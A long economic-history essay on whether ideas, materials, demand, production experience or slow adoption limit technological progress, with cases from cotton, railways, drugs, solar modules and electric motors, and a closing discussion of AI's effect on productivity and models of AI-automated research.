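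The speed of the response depended on what machine makers already knew. Improvements to carding machines came first, because many were changes to parts of existing machines. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. British firms had little experience with gins, and gin patents did not peak until 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made no gins before the war, then went through four designs in four years.

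These inventions replaced part of the missing material. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22 percent of Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6 percent of other cotton. By 1866 to 1868, waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent, which closed between a third and a little over half of the gap. The relative price of Indian cotton also recovered. It fell against American cotton when the war began, but from October 1862 it climbed back to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was now far more abundant. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which were too scarce to attract much invention, had no comparable price recovery during the war.

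### Whether a missing material is only missing knowledge

Someone who thinks ideas set the pace can describe every shortage of materials as a shortage of knowledge. On this view, jet engines were delayed because nobody had worked out the right alloy, since nickel and chromium were in the ground all along. Such a broad definition of knowledge makes it true by definition that thinking limited progress, so it doesn't help with forecasting. It is more useful to ask whether more thinking, with the same workshops and supplies, would have produced the material or tool sooner.

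Wilkinson's boring mill could probably have been built earlier. It used iron and water power, which ironmasters had long had, and its main novelty was the way the bar passed through the cylinder. The engine could not be built well until the mill existed, but the mill seems to have been delayed by the lack of an idea, or of someone with a strong enough reason to look for one.

Twenty years later, other makers were using Wilkinson's principle, but Watt's firm still struggled to build such a mill at its new works near Birmingham. Grace's Guide reports that the mill vibrated when the firm first tried it, on 1 December 1796. Engineers changed the gears, replaced some of them with belts, ordered a larger bar from another ironworks and installed a different engine to drive the mill. The large mill did not go into service until October 1799, and its first job, a 64-inch cylinder, took 27.5 days.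 At that rate it could bore about 13 such cylinders a year, no matter how many good engine designs existed. Better theory might have predicted the vibration and saved some of those three years, but the firm would still have needed the bar, and each cylinder would still have taken weeks.

New alloys need trials as well. The direct way to find out whether a metal will survive 1,000 hours in a turbine is to heat a sample under load for six weeks. With a better theory, metallurgists can test fewer alloys, and with more furnaces they can test many at once. Each full test still takes six weeks, although a good theory may let them predict its result from a shorter one.

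Engineers at Junkers, an aircraft and engine manufacturer in wartime Germany, knew that nickel and chromium would make their jet engine last longer, but the country did not have enough of either. They redesigned the engine to use less, partly by making the turbine blades hollow and cooling them with air. The redesign made up for some of the missing metal, much as new machines in Lancashire had made up for some of the missing American cotton. The engine was good enough for combat, but it typically lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

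## Market demand and learning from production

Inventors who improved machines for Indian cotton had ready customers, because Lancashire's mills had little else to spin. A lack of customers can limit progress, because firms fund research when they expect sales. Makers also learn by producing, so they learn less when few people buy.

Kremer's population evidence could not separate the effect of more buyers from that of more inventors. Studies of single industries can separate these effects better, because the market for one product can grow while the number of researchers in the country stays about the same.

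### Railway patents

Schmookler's *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) compared about 90,000 American railway patents with the industry's investment and share prices over roughly a century. He wanted to know whether waves of invention caused the booms in railway building or accompanied them.

| Turning point | Share prices | Investment | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn of the 1870s | 1875 | 1876 | 1877 |
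| Peak around 1890 | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Low of the 1890s | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| Highest point of all | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Peak of the 1920s | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Low of the 1930s | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

Patents usually reached their peaks and troughs one to three years after investment did. The Patent Office took about a year to grant a patent before the First World War and about two years between the wars, so invention and investment rose and fell at roughly the same time. It is therefore unlikely that each wave of inventions caused the boom that came with it. Nor does it seem to have caused the next boom, since railway investment and patents reached their highest points almost together. If each wave had caused the next boom, railway investment should have peaked one wave after patents, in the 1920s.

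Schmookler also tested whether a few major inventions had driven railway investment while thousands of minor patents followed it. He had an assistant list about 250 of the most important railway inventions, and he settled doubtful dates in favour of the inventions coming first. Even so, the inventions led investment at six turning points and followed it at six. He accepted that the inventions that founded the industry had to come before any investment in it.

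He argued that railway investment means sales for the firms that build locomotives and track. The more locomotives a firm expects to sell, the more it can earn from improving them. Many firms also set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales. An independent inventor with several half-finished ideas had good reason to finish the one that would sell. Defects in new equipment appeared once it was in service, which gave inventors problems to work on.

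When road transport began to take the railways' traffic after about 1910, investors and inventors "turned to more remunerative fields", as Schmookler put it. Railway patents fell for decades. The railways lost these inventors, but they presumably kept inventing in other fields.

### Demand and what science makes possible

Demand-pull is the view that invention follows expected sales. By the 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that these studies confused demand with need and neglected what science had made possible. People have needed a cure for cancer for thousands of years without knowing how to make one. Demand in economics is narrower than need, because it requires buyers who would pay a particular price for a particular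 product. Almost any successful product meets some need, so finding a need behind each one cannot show that demand caused the innovation.

Schmookler's own evidence is open to a similar complaint. His assistants searched the histories of about 1,000 important inventions in railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining, and found only one or two that a scientific discovery had directly prompted. But most of the histories mentioned no stimulus at all. Schmookler also allowed that science might have made many of the inventions possible, as a body of knowledge that people could consult when they needed it.

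Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, tested the effects of demand and scientific opportunity on invention using one set of patents. His team read 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations had received in 1976 and 1977, and recorded the industry each invention came from and the industries that would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, the amount an industry invested explained 54 percent of the variation in how many inventions of production equipment it attracted. In Schmookler's later work on up to 23 industries, the figure had been 85 to 92 percent. Schmookler had also found that industries with twice the investment attracted about twice as many inventions, while in Scherer's logarithmic analysis they attracted only about 60 percent more. For inventions of new materials, demand explained no more than a fifth of the variation.

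Scherer then sorted the patents by the industry that had produced them. An industry's sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in patents. Once he let the effect of sales differ between seven kinds of technology, such as organic chemistry, electronics and metallurgy, the share rose to 81 percent. An extra million dollars of sales went with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in mainly mechanical industries. Patenting habits vary a lot between industries and may explain some of this gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Scherer concluded that both demand and opportunity matter.

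He also checked whether industries with fast-rising wages attracted more inventions of equipment, as Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution might suggest, and found that they did not. But comparing wage growth over five years within one country is a weak test of that account.

### Ageing patients and new drugs

In all these comparisons, high sales may be the result of past inventions rather than the cause of new ones, because a good product creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by using changes in the ages of the American population, which drug companies did not cause. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take.

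They divided drugs into 33 categories and calculated the potential market M for category c in period t as

$$M_{ct}=\sum_a u_{ca}\,i_{at}$$

where i is the total income of age group a in that period and u is the share of its income that the group spends on such drugs. They kept u fixed at its level in the late 1990s, so M changes only because the age groups grow or shrink in number and income. They then estimated how the number of newly approved drugs N depends on it:

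$$E[N_{ct}]=\exp(\alpha\ln M_{ct}+\zeta_c+\mu_t)$$

The term ζ allows for permanent differences between categories, and μ for anything that affects all categories in the same period. The coefficient α is an elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in new drugs when the potential market grows by 1 percent. The data cover approvals from 1970 to 2000, including 2,203 non-generic drugs, 442 of which contained an active ingredient new to the American market.

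| Version of the estimate | α, all non-generic drugs | α, drugs with new ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Every category given equal weight | 1.8 (could be chance) | 4.6 |
| Antibiotics left out | 1.7 (could be chance) | 4.1 (could be chance) |
| Separate trends for the major classes of drug | 2.9 (could be chance) | 7.6 (could be chance) |
| No allowance for the period (μ left out) | 0.22 | 0.41 |

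In separate data from doctors' surgeries, a 1 percent rise in the potential market for drugs went with a rise of about 4 percent in their actual use. New drugs therefore appeared roughly in proportion to use, which makes an elasticity near 4 less implausible than it looks. The estimated elasticity hardly changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding, for the years of life lost to each group of diseases, or for the arrival of biotechnology.

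The weaker rows of the table mostly reflect imprecise estimates, since ageing is slow and smooth, which makes it hard to tell apart from other trends. It is more puzzling that pharmaceutical patents showed no clear response to the American market. Acemoglu and Linn suggest several explanations, including that companies may respond to profits more in the later stages of research than in earlier ones. If so, demand affects which discoveries become products more than which discoveries people make.

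A later study with better data found a much smaller effect. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) estimates the elasticity of innovation to expected market size at 0.23, which means that a 10 percent larger market brings about 2 percent more new drugs. On average, one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. Both studies find a positive effect, which is good evidence that potential sales influence which diseases get researched, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

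### Why demand says less about the total

Evidence that a bigger market attracts more invention does not show that bigger markets produce more invention overall. Suppose a country's 90 pharmaceutical chemists divide themselves between heart drugs and antibiotics in proportion to sales. The two markets start out equal, so 45 chemists work on each. Then the market for heart drugs doubles, and 60 chemists work on heart drugs and 30 on antibiotics. New heart drugs now appear twice as often as new antibiotics. Anyone comparing the two categories would find that the elasticity of invention with respect to market size is exactly 1, even though the total number of new drugs has not changed.

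Acemoglu and Linn's main estimate is a comparison of this kind, because μ removes changes common to all categories. They point this out and show that the elasticity falls to 0.22 without μ. Even 0.22 is a poor guide to how the total responds, because other influences on drug approvals also changed over those 30 years.

If both markets in the example doubled, the chemists would have no reason to move from one to the other. Companies would compete for them, and their pay would rise. The companies would develop more drugs only as higher pay drew people into chemistry from other work, or as they bought equipment that made each chemist more productive. Both take time, and training a chemist takes years. In the short run, a shortage of researchers can limit total research output while demand determines what they work on.

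Studies that test whether invention changed direction tend to find that it did. The inventors in Hanlon's study of cotton shifted their attention without textile invention rising elsewhere. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears, which became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, they became much more efficient but little cheaper.

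There is also some evidence on whether demand affects the total amount of invention. In earlier work, Schmookler had found that American patent applications rose and fell with the employment of all resources in the economy between 1869 and 1938. He was unsure why. People may invent less in a depression, or they may just patent less of what they invent. Over longer periods, demand very probably affects the total, because a richer economy can afford to train and employ more researchers.

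If machines could do the thinking cheaply, this limit would loosen somewhat. Companies would still need enough sales to cover the trials and the factory, but they would need fewer to repay the whole project. They could then work on heart drugs without neglecting antibiotics, and on rare diseases that now have too few patients to justify the expense.

### Wright's curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. Planners still use his equation, for example in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies it to power stations that nobody has built yet:

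$$Y=aX^{b}$$

Here Y is the average cost of a unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^b. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. After ten doublings, when total output has grown about a thousandfold, a unit costs about 11 percent of what it did at the start.

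Wright found a learning rate of roughly 20 percent for labour. The rate for raw materials was much lower, about 5 percent per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). Workers rivet a wing together faster with practice, but the wing still needs nearly as much aluminium.

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into growth theory in 1962 as "learning by doing". He treated experience as a by-product of investment, because each new machine gives the people who make and use it new problems to solve. On this view, technology improves partly through production, without anyone setting out to do research.

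Aircraft makers seem willing to pay for such experience. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes estimates by the economist Lanier Benkard that manufacturers price a new aircraft at up to 50 percent below its cost. Low prices bring in orders, and filling those orders makes later aircraft cheaper to build. Low prices may also drive out competitors, so learning is only part of the motive.

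### Why solar modules became cheap

Silicon solar panels, or modules, are the best-known modern example of Wright's curve. Their cost has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total capacity ever made. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out how much of the fall came from learning. In 2015 prices, a module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

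They began with an engineering formula that builds up the cost per watt from three components, which are silicon, other materials, and the costs that depend on the size of the plant, such as labour and machinery. The total then depends on things that engineers can measure, including the thickness of the silicon and the module's efficiency, the share of sunlight it converts. Many of these changed at once, so the difficulty is to decide how much each contributed. For efficiency, written η (eta), the contribution is

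$$\Delta C_{\eta}=-\left(\tilde C_1+\tilde C_2+\tilde C_3\right)\ln\frac{\eta_{\text{end}}}{\eta_{\text{start}}}$$

where each C̃ is a kind of average of one component's cost at the start and end of the period:

$$\tilde C_i=\frac{C_{i,\text{end}}-C_{i,\text{start}}}{\ln C_{i,\text{end}}-\ln C_{i,\text{start}}}$$

Between 1980 and 2001, the three averages add up to about $12.30 per watt. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. Multiplying $12.30 by 0.49 gives about $6, roughly a quarter of the $25 fall in cost over those years.

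| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Main cause, according to Kavlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8 percent | 15.2 percent | 23 percent | Research |
| Cost of other materials for a given area | — | — | 21 percent | Half research, half scale |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16 percent | Mostly other industries |
| Silicon used, including waste, as a thickness | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 14 percent | Research |
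| Area of a wafer (the slice of silicon in each cell) | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11 percent | Research |
| Modules a typical plant made in a year | 17,200 | 3.35 million | 11 percent | Scale |
| Yield (share of output without faults) | 75 percent | 95 percent | 7 percent | Learning by doing |
| Other plant costs | — | — | −4 percent | Unclear |

In total, research accounts for 59 percent of the fall, larger scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for only 7 percent. After 2001, as plants grew much larger, scale became about as important as research.

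These shares depend on how the categories are defined. Kavlak and colleagues counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it was a small improvement from routine manufacturing. They assigned most changes wholly to one cause, although factory workers may well have helped reduce silicon waste or make larger wafers. But even if those two changes were attributed entirely to learning by doing, its share would still be only about a third.

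Demand was important despite the small share for learning. Nobody would have built a plant to make 3.35 million modules a year in 1980, because nobody could have sold that many. Companies also paid for much of the research because they expected sales, which governments encouraged with subsidies and purchase rules. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that private companies contributed half the effect of research, roughly their share of research spending. On that assumption, policies that enlarged the market account for about 60 percent of the fall in cost, through private research, scale and learning. If private research achieved nothing, the figure would still be close to a third.

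Some of the progress in solar power began outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip makers' methods for growing crystals. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) identified 81 innovations that made solar power cheaper, most of which came from outside the industry, according to the trade publication pv magazine. Making more solar modules could not have produced those outside innovations, although making more chips may have helped.

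### Whether output lowers costs or low costs raise output

A curve that relates cost only to cumulative output attributes the whole fall in cost to experience. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that this counts savings from research as learning by doing. Lower costs can also cause output to rise, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

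The curve can even appear when production teaches nothing. Suppose that cumulative output X grows at a steady rate g, and that cost Y falls at a steady rate h because of discoveries in some other industry. Then

$$X=X_0e^{gt},\qquad Y=Y_0e^{-ht}=Y_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-h/g}$$

which is Wright's equation with b equal to −h/g. If output grows by 30 percent a year and cost falls by 8 percent, cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling, the same as for solar modules. No amount of data on such an industry could show whether making more would have lowered the cost any faster.

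In the Second World War, the American government ordered weapons because it needed them to win, not because they had become cheap. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used this to separate cost savings due to production experience from those due to outside progress. Production first rose and then declined, which broke the usual link between output and time, according to a summary from INET Oxford, an economics research institute. When production slows, experience builds up more slowly, so savings from experience should slow too, while savings from outside progress should continue as before. Lafond and colleagues found that growing experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs.

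So production does lower costs, though perhaps by half as much as a simple Wright's curve would imply. This half also covers more causes than the 7 percent for solar modules, because it includes everything that grew along with wartime experience, and some of that may have been deliberate engineering research.

### What only production can teach

Some knowledge comes only from making things in quantity. Suppose an engineer at a solar factory thinks that handling the wafers differently would raise the share of usable modules from 75 to 77 percent. An effect that small could be lost in random variation, so the factory would have to make about 7,000 modules with each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. That would take ten months at a typical 1980 plant and less than two days at a typical 2012 plant.

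A cleverer engineer could choose better changes to try, or examine the broken modules closely enough to learn the same thing from fewer of them. But the factory still has to make some modules, and it can afford to do so only if people buy most of them. Better thinking about what to try therefore helps most in industries that already have large sales. In a new industry with few customers, engineers may come up with ideas for improving production faster than the factory can test them.

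Much of what Kavlak and colleagues call research also required production, because it includes work on experimental production lines. A team that wants thinner wafers has to saw silicon and see how much of it breaks. So the 59 percent does not measure what thought could have achieved by itself, and the 7 percent leaves out some of the progress that required production.

Simulation is the main exception, because engineers who can calculate how a wafer bends and cracks can try a thousand ways of handling it on a computer and make only the best few. This works when they know the physics well and know the conditions in the factory. A simulation leaves out causes nobody thought to include, such as a worn roller or an impurity in one supplier's silicon, and these are often the faults that production reveals. Engineers also need measurements from real production to check the simulation. Once they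 have them, the simulation can replace many production runs, but a factory making a wholly new product has no such measurements when it opens.

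## The slow spread of new technology

A useful invention may take decades to change how much an economy produces, even if factories can make it cheaply. Firms already own equipment that works, and they may have to reorganise before the new technology helps much or wait for other inventions that make it usable. People also need time to learn to use it.

Existing equipment can delay the adoption of a new technology even when the owner understands the technology perfectly. Suppose an old factory spends $90 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes. A new factory would spend only $75, but it would also have to earn back $20 per unit in construction costs, for a total of $95. The owner does better to keep the old factory, because the money spent building it is gone either way. The new design spreads only as old factories wear out, as the industry grows, or as designers improve it enough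 to bring its total cost below $90.

### Hybrid corn

Seed corn avoids most of these obstacles, because farmers plant it afresh every year in the same fields with much the same machines. American farmers nevertheless took up hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing selected strains, at very different times and speeds. To compare regions, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids:

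$$P(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

K is the ceiling, the share that hybrids eventually reach. The slope b sets how fast they spread, and a sets when they start. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is a little over four years in a region with a slope of 1 and nearly nine in one with a slope of 0.5.

S-shaped curves explained at least 98 percent of the variation, according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, but many things spread in this pattern, so a good fit does not identify the cause. Regional differences are more informative. Griliches found that hybrids spread faster, and reached a higher final level of use, where switching was more profitable.

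The starting dates depended on the seed suppliers, because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. Some apparently slow adoption was therefore due to unfinished research, which funding for more breeders could have sped up. In *Science*, Griliches (1960) reported the same S-shaped adoption curve for farm machines such as combines and corn pickers, and for doctors' use of new drugs.

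### Electric motors in American factories

Factory electrification took much longer. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, all the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

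Factories probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. In the 1890s some new factories began to use "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But the fuel for generating electricity made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total production costs.

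The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and with no shafts overhead they could install cranes and better lighting. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same workers, machines and floor space. These were probably the more successful cases, since Crocker collected them from people keen enough to report at engineering meetings.

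The shares below come from Devine, except those for 1889 and 1904, which come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), by the economic historian Paul David. The last column is approximate because nobody collected full figures on how factories arranged their motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery | How factories used them |
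|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5 percent | In place of the steam engine |
| 1899 | Under 5 percent | For groups of machines, in some new factories |
| 1904 | 11 percent | For groups, and on some large machines |
| 1909 | 25 percent | Mostly for groups |
| 1919 | 53 percent | For groups, with individual motors spreading |
| 1929 | 78 percent | Mostly one per machine in new installations |

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes most of the delay in electrifying factories before the 1920s to the fact that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Complementary inventions were also missing. Devine notes that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to individual motors. The price of electricity was also slow to fall. David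 reports that the real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. David argues that a new technology should have its greatest effect on productivity growth only after more than half of its eventual users have adopted it. If the new method cuts costs by a fraction s and accounts for a share D of output, average cost is 1 − sD of its old level, and productivity grows at the rate

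$$g=\frac{s\,\dot D}{1-sD}$$

where Ḋ is the yearly increase in D. On an S-shaped curve that ends with everyone using the new method, Ḋ is greatest when D is one half. The bottom of the fraction keeps shrinking, so growth peaks slightly later. With a saving of 20 percent, the peak comes at 53 percent.

The switch to electric motors fits the timing of the 1920s rise in productivity, but its effect was too small to explain most of that rise. The middle of the range Crocker reported is 25 percent more output from the same inputs, or 20 percent less input per unit of output. Given the shares in the table, a gain of that size would have added about 0.4 percent a year to productivity between 1899 and 1909, and about 0.6 percent a year in each of the next two decades. Even if every factory had changed from shafts to individual motors during the 1920s and gained 25 percent, that would explain well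 under half of the decade's 76 percent rise in productivity.

David and Wright accept that electrification was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. The investment boom of the 1920s also let firms build new factories. Industries that electrified more did get more output from their capital, which is evidence that electrification had a real effect, but nobody can say exactly how much of the surge it caused.

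### Countries that adopted late

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over the previous two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lags were shorter for newer technologies. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption. Most of these countries did not have to invent these technologies themselves, so a lack of new ideas at the frontier cannot explain most of the delay.

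Steam power was slow to raise productivity even in Britain, where it was developed. Crafts (2004) estimated that it added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and about 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. It contributed most after 1850, roughly a century after Watt's invention. The delay reflects slow development as well as slow adoption, because the engine still wasted a lot of coal for much of that century.

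### When slow adoption holds back invention

Slow adoption delays a new technology's economic benefits, but it doesn't necessarily delay further invention. A mathematician can build on a theorem the day after someone proves it, even if no business ever uses it. Inventors depend on adoption only when they need the revenue it brings or learn from users.

Improvements in electric power depended on adoption. Steam turbines made electricity much cheaper only in large power stations, which needed many customers. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes around electric motors until enough factories wanted such lathes. Slow adoption by factories therefore held back the technology, and the improvements that did come brought in more users.

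Manufacturers' slowness to think of reorganising factories around electric motors can explain roughly the first decade or two of the delay, but not the rest. Reorganising a factory is arguably a thinking problem, and Devine finds that manufacturers needed a "fundamental change in viewpoint" to see electricity as more than a substitute for steam. The engineer H. C. Spaulding argued for group drive in 1891, eight years after the first factory motor, and a better thinker might have seen its advantages at once. But by 1904 most observers already expected individual motors to take over on nearly all large machines, and such motors did not become the most common arrangement until the late 1910s and 1920s.

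Each factory still needed its own plan, which took more thought. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free, apparently because many customers could not easily do this themselves. Better design could also have made more old factories worth replacing. In the example of the two factories, cutting the new one's running cost from $75 to $65 brings its total cost to $85, and the owner should then replace the old one at once. Plentiful and very good thinking could shorten the wait, but people would still have to build the factories and train the workers.

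### AI and American productivity in 2026

Policy analysts now apply the story of the electric factory to AI, as Rinehart (2026) did in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. AI has spread faster than the electric motor did. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI little or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

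Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). This growth is ordinary compared with recent years. The exchange operator CME Group lists 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone, but quarterly growth varies too much for one quarter to show a trend.

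Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees some early signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". The effects of spending on AI are clearer. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He estimates that this boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment, or by 0.6 percent if the rise in share prices is included. His simulation covers only demand and leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so these estimates do not measure AI's effect on technology.

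In July, Furman guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said most firms were not yet using AI on a large scale, some were getting less done per hour because their staff were still learning to use it, and perhaps a tenth had found good uses and gained a lot. The same article quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

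The firms in Furman's second group are an example of what economists call the productivity J-curve, which Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies to AI. A firm that retrains its staff and redesigns its work is making an investment, but the statistics count the hours and not the new knowledge, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that the rise had started in 2025. But by CME Group's figures, growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024.

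These statistics rule out a very large effect so far. If AI were already adding 5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the total could hardly be near 2 percent. The statistics are much less useful for detecting moderate gains. If the successful tenth of firms produce a tenth of output, and AI raised their productivity by 20 percent over three years, national productivity would rise by about 2 percent in total, or 0.7 percentage points a year. That is less than the change in the growth rate between 2023 and 2024. Revisions add uncertainty. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity figures for parts of 2024 and 2025 because it had overestimated hours worked, while its estimate of output stayed the same.

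A small effect today is also weak evidence about how large the effect will eventually be. The effect would be small if AI were not very useful, but also if it were very useful and most firms had not yet reorganised around it. Even a technology that transforms the economy may never produce a visible jump in growth. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that neither electrification nor the computer changed the long-run growth rate of the American economy. David warned against using the history of electric motors to predict when the benefits of another technology would arrive.

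The productivity figures also don't measure the technical frontier. Carollo and colleagues mention the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. Neither kind of progress required most businesses to adopt AI first. But AI developers do need money for chips and data centres, and much of it comes from investors who expect future sales. On 23 July 2026, amid worries about this spending, the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion of their market value. If businesses take too long to find profitable uses for AI, developers could find it harder to pay for the next generation of models, which could slow progress at the frontier.

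## How much faster research becomes when only thinking is automated

Forecasts of what would happen if machines could do all the thinking in research have to come from models, because the productivity figures for 2026 cannot show it. These forecasts differ enormously, mainly because modelers disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment.

### A century of progress in a decade

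*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* begins its argument for a very large acceleration with growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the amount of thinking AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, better models could do the same thinking with about a tenth of the computing power, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of research. Once AI does as much research thinking as people do, the total grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

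MacAskill and Moorhouse use Charles Jones's equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, to work out how fast research effort must grow to fit a century of progress into ten years. They define a century of progress as 100 years of productivity growth at 1.25 percent a year, or about a 3.5-fold rise. Total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, and the equation gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

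The calculation so far treats thinking as the only input. To allow for equipment and physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger. A footnote combines thinking with physical labour and equipment, using an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 and a weight of 0.7 on thinking. If thinking grows ten-million-fold and nothing else grows, research effort rises about 79,000-fold. With the same weights, it rises only about 105-fold at an elasticity of 0.8, and 3.3-fold at 0.5. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that they assumed for convenience.

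In another footnote, which credits Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel and have to wait for one another's experiments. Even if ideas never get harder to find, ten million times as much thinking then raises productivity growth only from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. They accept that the case for a century's progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" once ideas get harder to find.

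### A thousand times as much thinking

The two-input formula shows why such different forecasts can all fit the same history. Suppose again that thinking and equipment have equal weight and both start at 1, but only thinking increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after doubling thinking | After a thousandfold increase | After an unlimited increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 500 | No limit |
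| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | Just under 2 | 2 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by about an eighth after a doubling, but by a factor of 250 after a thousandfold increase. With data from only the doubling, an economist would need to measure research output to within a few percent to tell an elasticity of 0.8 from one of 0.5. Patents, papers and productivity figures are much less precise than that.

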